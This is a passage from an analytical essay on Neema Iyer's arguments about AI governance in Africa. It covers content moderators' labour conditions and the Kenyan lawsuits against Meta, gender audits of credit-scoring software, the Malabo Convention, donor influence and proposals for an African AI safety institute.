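JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, hires moderators from each country whose posts it reviews, and uses software mainly to remove spam, insults and posts that many users have reported. Digital rights activists praised the results. Elswah questions whether this could work on platforms much larger than JamiiForums, which has about three million users a day. But larger platforms also have more money, so the obstacle may be how little they earn from each Tanzanian user.

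Interviews by Shahid and colleagues support this. The 22 experts they interviewed worked on Swahili (six of them), Tamil and other Indian languages, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua, at universities, start-ups and companies including Meta and TikTok. They said a shortage of data was only part of the problem. Platforms hold huge amounts of text in these languages but restrict outsiders' access, and TikTok gives research access only to people in the United States and Europe. Swahili specialists had trouble buying the chips they needed in Kenya and Tanzania. A former Meta employee said the safety team prioritised the United States because most of the revenue came from Western markets.

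Shahid and colleagues interpret this as a legacy of colonialism. The former employee gives a simpler explanation, that the company neglects people who bring in little money.

Interviews can't show how often the software makes mistakes. Some of the complaints concern older models, such as Google's mBERT, and newer ones may handle Swahili grammar better. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Elswah worked on both.

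### Pay, trauma and informed consent

The people who moderate posts and label data for classifiers are central to Iyer's labour argument. The 2021 report uses the term "labour arbitrage" for hiring cheaper, less protected workers abroad. African workers help build products that earn billions but may get as little as $9 a day. Samasource paid that rate for data labelling in 2018, so it is little evidence of moderators' pay or of current wages. The report acknowledges that digital workers earn more than people in traditional local jobs.

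The report also argues that workers can't bargain well because they don't know what their work is worth. This argument seems weaker, because someone who learned that her labels had gone into a self-driving car would still be easy to replace. The report itself says workers are afraid to ask for more because platforms choose cheaper labour.

Elswah found a more serious kind of ignorance among moderators. Contractors hid what the job involved, so the moderators, like SafeBoda's users, agreed to something without knowing what it was. Some applicants thought they would be content "creators", and even the training was much milder than the work. The real material shocked one moderator, who stayed because other jobs were hard to find. Moderators had one hour of breaks a day, including lunch and the toilet, and several said that managers refused them extra time after they had seen something distressing.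 They couldn't tell their families about it either.

According to Iyer and colleagues, Facebook paid American moderators at least $1,000 each for mental health problems from the job, and more if they had post-traumatic stress disorder. It offered nothing to moderators abroad, who sometimes saw worse content. The American payments came from a $52 million legal settlement, so the gap exists partly because the American moderators had sued.

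The report acknowledges that stronger labour protection might drive employers away, and that African governments have loosened labour laws to attract them. It also says companies can hire in South Africa for up to 40 to 50 percent less than at home. If the saving is 45 percent, South African workers would still be 34 percent cheaper after a 20 percent pay rise. But an employer might compare them with workers in India or Ghana, and the South African workers could then lose the contract because of the rise.

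### The Kenyan lawsuits

Lawsuits in Kenya have become the main test of whether Meta is responsible for its contractors' workers. Samasource, now called Sama, did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued over working conditions in May 2022. Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023, arguing that Meta was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*).

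By then Sama was giving up moderation, and more than 180 moderators had lost or were losing their jobs. Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel, which hired new people instead of them, so the moderators added Majorel to their lawsuit. In September 2024 a Kenyan court ruled that they could sue Meta over the layoffs.

Meta has argued in each of its big Kenyan cases that it can't be liable there because it is registered in America, according to an Economist article that Gathimba cites. Sama's chief executive has said she regrets taking on the moderation work.

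The dispute has since grown. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a claim averaging 120 million shillings a person. One of the workers accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who didn't comply. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations and tighter rules on outsourcing. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged*, describes the legal dispute as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed.

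There is some evidence for the fear that employers will leave. Elswah's interviewees said that Meta had moved its moderation to Ghana, though nobody had officially confirmed it. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after another Meta contract ended, and said it had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama had stopped moderating by then, so most of these jobs were probably in data labelling. The layoffs show how much a Kenyan contractor can depend on one client, but they aren't evidence that the lawsuits drove Meta away. The fear still matters politically. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

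### Online violence and Iyer's sympathy for platforms

Iyer discussed content moderation again at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, on a panel about protecting vulnerable groups. According to the unofficial captions in IGF's *Click with care* (2025), she described research with 3,000 women across Africa, one in three of whom had experienced online violence. She said this had led them to delete their online identities, and that many didn't know how to report abuse or expected the authorities to ignore them.

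She didn't say how the researchers had chosen the women or what they counted as violence, and both could change the result greatly. A survey that counts insults will find more victims than one that counts only threats, and a survey of women who are often online will probably find more than a survey of all women. So the "one in three" figure describes the women in the study and may not hold for African women in general. She also didn't say how many of the victims had deleted their accounts.

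Iyer described a separate study of women politicians on social media during Uganda's 2021 election. The women were often targets of sexualised abuse, and some stayed offline out of fear. Uganda alone has about 50 languages, she said, and platforms don't prioritise them because the market is small. When neither the police nor the platform responds to complaints, people come to see abuse as normal. She also warned that governments have used cybercrime and data protection laws to punish women and activists, so she isn't simply asking for more laws against harmful speech.

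Because platforms remove posts only after the damage is done, and sometimes not at all, Iyer suggested "design friction". For example, a platform could ask someone who is about to post an insult whether they really want to share it. Unless it asked this before every post, the platform would still need software that recognises insults in Luganda or Acholi. Iyer acknowledged that platforms have also quietly hidden posts by feminists and people writing about race or colonialism. She wanted governments, civil society and platforms to set the rules together, without treating the platforms as enemies.

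She had been sympathetic to technology companies on the podcast too, telling Mackereth that they face an immense task and that moderation is a difficult problem with "no clear solution". If people are racist, she said, changing the technology only puts a plaster over it. The 2021 report is harsher, accusing platforms of amplifying unrest and then "turning a blind eye". The two views are compatible, since deciding whether a joke about an ethnic group is incitement is hard in any language, but Facebook could still have translated its rules into Amharic.

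## What Iyer means by African participation

Iyer's answer to most of these problems is that Africans should say what they want from technology before anyone sells it to their governments. She made the case on the podcast with Mackereth, probably in July 2021. She didn't set it out in steps, but it seems to have four:

1. People who live with a technology know about needs that distant designers miss.
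2. There isn't much AI in Africa yet, so most choices are still open.
3. Once a government has bought a system, it is usually too late to object.
4. So Africans should decide beforehand which systems and data they want, and then keep checking the results.

In a 2025 podcast interview, Her Media Diary's *Achieving Digital Safety Through Creativity*, Iyer described a local need that a developer in California would be unlikely to work on. Her mother spent about two years getting a housing office to transfer a house that had been in Iyer's grandmother's name. She went back every two weeks or so and often found that an official was away. The experience convinced Iyer that digital services could be worth having.

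A developer could acquire local knowledge by asking Africans for it. The need for that knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't show that they should have the final say. To show that, Iyer also needs to claim that people have a right to decide about the systems that will govern them. She seems to believe this but doesn't argue for it separately.

African developers can miss things too. Speaking to Mackereth about Ugandan women who are offline, Iyer asked, "How do we even know how they feel about anything?" In 2025 she said her bigger worry was "flattening", where companies treat African women as if they were all the same. She said local AI companies do this too, and gave the example of people who talk about "a Ugandan accent" in a country with many languages.

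### Whether the choices are still open

A lot of AI is now used in Africa. *Towards Afro-feminist AI*, a 2023 handbook that Sinha and Zulfa wrote for Pollicy and Iyer reviewed, already described "a large uptake" of AI across the continent, including health chatbots in Kenya. Junck (2026) writes in *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa’s Digital Present* that adoption is accelerating. Iyer said in 2025 that she uses AI every day.

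The rules are less settled than the technology. CIPIT (2026), a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that East African governments are still considering how existing laws apply to AI as its use in public administration expands. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, cite an index that covers 41 African countries. Only 11 of them showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. (The index's researchers collected their data between 2021 and 2023, so the number has probably risen.)

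So a weaker version of Iyer's second step still holds. Africans can no longer decide whether AI arrives, but they can still influence which decisions a ministry hands over to software and on what terms.

Whether an objection comes too late depends on how hard the decision is to reverse. SafeBoda could amend its privacy notices after a regulator found fault with them. A government that has borrowed money for a city's cameras can't easily return them, and nobody can recall a database of faces once a foreign company has copied it. Iyer's case for deciding early is strongest for purchases like these.

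### What she proposes and who would have to act

Some of the proposals are Iyer's own and others come from the report she wrote with three colleagues in 2021.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A gender audit of each AI system every year | Governments and regional bodies, though she doesn't say who would pay | Iyer, to Mackereth |
| Risk assessments and public consultation | Developers | Iyer, to Stanford HAI |
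| Open procurement, with published costs and terms | Governments | Iyer and colleagues |
| Stronger unions for digital workers | Workers, across borders | Iyer and colleagues; Iyer, to Digital Earth |
| Help for companies to comply with data protection law | Governments | Iyer, to Digital Earth |
| Common digital rules through the African Continental Free Trade Area | Its 54 member countries | Iyer and colleagues; Iyer, to Stanford HAI |
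| A broader Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cyber security and data protection | The African Union, then each country | Iyer and colleagues; Iyer, to Stanford HAI |

Open procurement matters most to the argument about timing, because people can't object to a contract before it is signed if they don't know about it. Iyer and colleagues also want governments to consult civil rights groups and other members of the public before they agree to terms with foreign investors.

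Unions in a single country can't stop an employer from moving the work elsewhere. Common labour rules across the free trade area would make a move from Kenya to Ghana less attractive, though the employer could still leave the continent.

Iyer told Digital Earth that African governments fine companies for breaking data protection law but have no programme to help them comply. Such a programme would help a start-up that doesn't understand the law, but it would do little about a lender that profits from breaking it. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found none of seven major loan apps in Kenya complied with the country's data protection law. They propose binding minimum standards for lenders and compensation for borrowers, which seem better suited to such lenders than help with compliance.

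### Afrofeminism and the gender audit

The gender audit comes out of Iyer's Afrofeminism, which starts from the experience of African women, including the effects of colonialism, racism, class and ethnicity. She objects to the phrase "woman of colour" because it implies a colourless woman at the centre of the movement. She also doubts that feminism should aim for equality with men, asking Mackereth "But like to which man", since a poor Ugandan man has far fewer opportunities than a rich one. She prefers to define feminism as freedom. In her essay for the Goethe-Institut, she writes that there are many African feminisms, which differ by region.

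Iyer said little about how an audit would work, except that it should look every year for good and bad effects on women and other marginalised groups. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lender in Kampala uses software that scores applicants from their phone records. In one year, 6,500 men and 3,500 women apply. The software approves 60 percent of the men (3,900) and 45 percent of the women (1,575).

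The gap doesn't prove that the software is unfair, because the women might be less likely to repay. So the auditor looks at borrowers whose scores were barely high enough to get a loan. If 90 percent of these women repay but only 80 percent of these men do, the software has probably underrated women near the cut-off. One reason might be that a woman who shares a phone with her husband leaves less data. The auditor could check this by comparing women who share a phone with women who don't.

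The lender has no repayment data on the people it turned down. To learn whether they would have repaid, it would have to lend to some of them at random. This would resemble the training loans that Iyer and her co-authors condemn, but the lender could address much of their objection by telling these borrowers about the experiment and capping their debt.

Even equal approval rates might not help women. If the loans cost several hundred percent a year, some of the women who get one will be worse off than those the software refused. Iyer's question about which man women are being compared with is useful here, because a lender can treat women as badly as it treats poor men. The audit would also have to measure what borrowers pay in total, how many take out a second loan to repay the first, and whether the lender contacts their families.

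To do all this, the auditor needs the gender, score, decision and repayment record for each application, and a way to run test cases through the software. If the lender doesn't record gender, somebody has to add it, which creates more sensitive data. The auditor would also have to interview women who never applied because they have no suitable phone.

Small groups are harder to audit. If 175 of the women are rural widows, the margin of error on their approval rate is about 7 percentage points either way, so a single year's audit could miss a real problem.

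A lender would probably refuse to open its scoring software to an outsider unless a law required it. CIPESA's *African Lawyers Must Move From Using AI to Shaping its Governance* urges lawyers to develop strategies for obtaining evidence about algorithms and to test existing laws in court. An auditor of an automated welfare system would compare how often the software wrongly refuses women and men. The ministry would hold most of the records, but it might also have ordered the audit.

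Sinha and Zulfa go further than a yearly check and want gender impact assessments throughout design and use. They sort AI systems by how likely and how severe the harm is. If both are high, the government should ban the system until its makers have fixed the problems. If nobody can estimate the risk, the system shouldn't go into use. They class credit scoring as high-risk and suggest mandatory pilots and limits on which data lenders may use.

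### The Malabo Convention and the African Union's AI strategy

The African Union adopted the Malabo Convention in June 2014, but 15 countries had to ratify it for it to take effect. Iyer and colleagues counted only eight ratifications. Mauritania became the fifteenth country to ratify in May 2023, and Power Law Africa (*African Union*, 2023) expected the convention to take effect on 8 June that year. It has been in force since 2023, and 20 of 55 countries have ratified it, according to Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* (2026).

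As of July 2024, many of the countries that matter most to Iyer's argument had not ratified the convention (African Union, 2024). Nigeria and South Africa had only signed it, and Uganda, Kenya, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe had done neither. Unless they have joined since, a broader convention wouldn't bind them.

By April 2026, 44 African countries had their own data protection laws and 37 had working data protection authorities, according to CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026). A treaty would now be most useful where data or companies cross borders.

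Iyer told Stanford HAI that the Malabo Convention should take account of digital sovereignty, a country or region's ability to set the rules for its own data, networks and digital services. She also wanted it to promote data flows between countries and protect freedom of information, particularly against internet shutdowns. *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention* (Diallo, 2024) also describes updating it as a challenge. Youth Democracy Cohort notes that the convention has no mechanism to monitor compliance and doesn't require transparency about algorithms. An update could be slow. If new provisions took as long to gather 15 ratifications as the original did, rules agreed in 2026 would take effect in 2035.

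The African Union has moved faster with its 2024 Continental AI Strategy, which doesn't need ratification but isn't binding. It sets out 15 areas for action. Segun and colleagues describe its safety measures: technical standards, flexible regulation of advanced AI, a yearly conference, and a group of experts on peace and security, which the African Union has since appointed. Regulating early is close to what Iyer wants, but none of these measures is a gender audit or gives a borrower or a refugee any say over a particular system.

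Junck writes that the African Union's efforts often stall because individual countries do little. Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, in *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, published in November 2026, trace how outside pressure from EU law and from competition between the United States and China also influences African rules. An African parliament can freely choose to copy a European law, but Iyer presumably hopes for more than that.

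The framework that six West African countries adopted in July 2026 may be a better example of what she has in mind. Whitehead (2026), in *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*, reports that an advocacy organisation, Niyel, led the initiative. Civil society can evidently help write the rules, but this example doesn't show whether it can stop a purchase.

### Who gains power from participation

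African governments have bought surveillance systems willingly, so more digital sovereignty could give more power to the people Iyer fears. Segun and colleagues report that Nigeria's government asked Twitter in 2022 for access to delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile to the government. Iyer and colleagues recommend that technology companies open offices in Africa, partly so that they pay tax there, but governments could then threaten the staff in those offices.

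Iyer's reply is in her proposals for the convention, since a treaty that protected freedom of information would limit governments as well as companies. Her co-authored report also calls for data protection agencies that are independent of government. Her position is coherent, but it depends on governments accepting limits on themselves, and those that shut down the internet have the least reason to do so.

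The newest continental rules still leave most of the power with states. In October 2026, African Union members validated a framework for what they call the sovereign governance of health data. Member states would "govern, protect and use" the data, according to allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026). The members had consulted stakeholders since 2025, but a patient could still disagree with her government about what to do with her records.

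Consultation can also leave people with no influence. Sinha and Zulfa themselves write that participation in design often isn't genuine, because people can't really opt out, lack the time or money to take part, and rarely see their comments change anything. Kenya's data protection regulator, for example, drafted guidance on AI, and CIPESA, a digital policy group based in Kampala, commented that the draft cited only national laws and ignored the African Union's. One would have to compare the final guidance with the draft to know whether the consultation was more than a formality.

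People may also be consulted only about how to use AI, after someone else has decided to use it. A researcher working from an Afro-feminist perspective wrote for APC in 2025 that governments, donors and civil society had all come to accept that AI would bring development. If everyone at a meeting already believes this, nobody is likely to propose an alternative such as hiring more clerks for the housing office.

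Asked about her hopes for influencing governments, Iyer told Mackereth that a small part of civil society might or might not affect what governments buy, "but at the very least, we need to try". She also tries to widen who takes part. In Her Media Diary she said that some people avoid meetings in big hotels because they feel unwelcome there, so Pollicy tries to hold its annual Data Fest at universities or similar places. Such venues make it easier for people to speak, although officials still don't have to listen to them.

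Even a government that listens may not be able to get what people ask for. Segun and colleagues report that Africa has under 1 percent of the world's supercomputers and about 2 percent of its data centres. Iyer acknowledges the shortage of money and technical skills. In 2025 she advised young technologists to build something small and useful that needn't grow or make money, and said AI tools had made this much easier. That is reasonable advice for building a website or a game, but it doesn't help a country that wants its own large language model. Many of the tools she recommends also come from the foreign companies whose dominance she criticises.

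### Donors and Meta

Iyer's field depends on foreign money. She told Mackereth that donors decide what African organisations can work on, and called this neocolonial. One call for proposals on disinformation was mainly about attacking China and Russia. She was infuriated that donors brought their "proxy fights" to countries with problems of their own. Junck makes a similar complaint about donors in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, in an article about a report that the foundation Luminate funded.

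For *Afrofeminist Data Futures*, Iyer and Garnett Achieng studied how feminist movements in Africa use data. Their team spoke to about 40 movements, many of which were behind in their use of data and distrusted large technology companies. Facebook, a company Pollicy criticises, paid Pollicy for the research. Iyer told Digital Earth that the funding was odd, but that she had always wanted to study the subject.

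The finding about distrust suggests that Facebook didn't censor the results. But Facebook had chosen the topic by calling for proposals on how feminists use data. A funder with no stake in the answer might have requested research on Facebook's own handling of feminists' data.

In 2021 Facebook also appointed Iyer to its Global Women's Safety Advisory Board. In Her Media Diary she admitted that a small organisation wants to air its grievances but worries about losing access if it complains too much. She added that Meta's staff in Africa are conflicted too, and that the board had taught her how complicated online safety is. She could say little else because of a non-disclosure agreement.

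There is no sign that the appointment silenced her. In August 2022 she told Stanford HAI that Meta's moderators in Kenya were "underpaid, inhumanely treated". The appointment may have made her more sympathetic to platforms, but she was already sympathetic on the podcast in 2021, and it isn't clear whether the sympathy or the appointment came first. The agreement is a bigger problem because it prevents outsiders from finding out whether Meta ever took her advice, so she can't show that this kind of participation works, even if it does.

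### Grant proposals and useful AI

In *How will funders respond to AI-generated proposals?*, Iyer (2023) is enthusiastic about AI as a writing tool. She had spent much of her career raising money, and AI now did in minutes what used to take her hours, such as cutting an application to fit a character limit. She thinks it could also help organisations that can't afford a professional grant writer and applicants whose English might otherwise count against them, but that it is "unlikely" to be the great equaliser in fundraising.

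Her reason is that funders still decide who gets the money, and they receive more applications when applications are easier to write. Suppose a funder gives ten grants a year and the number of applicants rises from 100 to 300. The average chance of success falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent, however good the proposals are. Iyer warns that if the funder then uses AI to choose among the proposals, the software may favour those that resemble its own writing and put marginalised groups at a disadvantage.

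Iyer discusses several responses, including a lottery among eligible applicants and a single proposal that every funder would accept. Another is participatory grantmaking, in which the communities a grant is meant to help take part in choosing who receives it. Their role in the decision makes this the clearest case in her work of participation with real power, though she notes that it could be slow and expensive.

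By 2025 Iyer was using AI for writing, game development and art. She found its progress scary and fascinating, and expected many people to suffer from losing their jobs. She still encouraged African women to try it and form their own opinions. She objected to losing one's own voice, and said she stops wanting to read something as soon as she can tell that AI wrote it.

### Calls for an African AI safety institute

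Other African researchers have proposed a more technical form of participation. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues called for an institute that would test locally developed AI models, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced models. They also want tests in at least 25 African languages and a yearly forum on safety. At the time, no African country had an AI safety institute, though Kenya had joined the international network of such institutes.

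They share Iyer's view that global debates leave Africans out, and also want affected communities to help decide how governments use AI. But testing a model is different from auditing its effects. An institute's tests might show that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili. The same tests wouldn't show that a clinic had replaced its only nurse with the chatbot, which a gender audit should pick up. The institute could train people to do both.

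An African safety institute would also need money. Segun and colleagues address their plan partly to companies and non-profits as funders, so the institute could come to depend on them in the way Iyer complains about.
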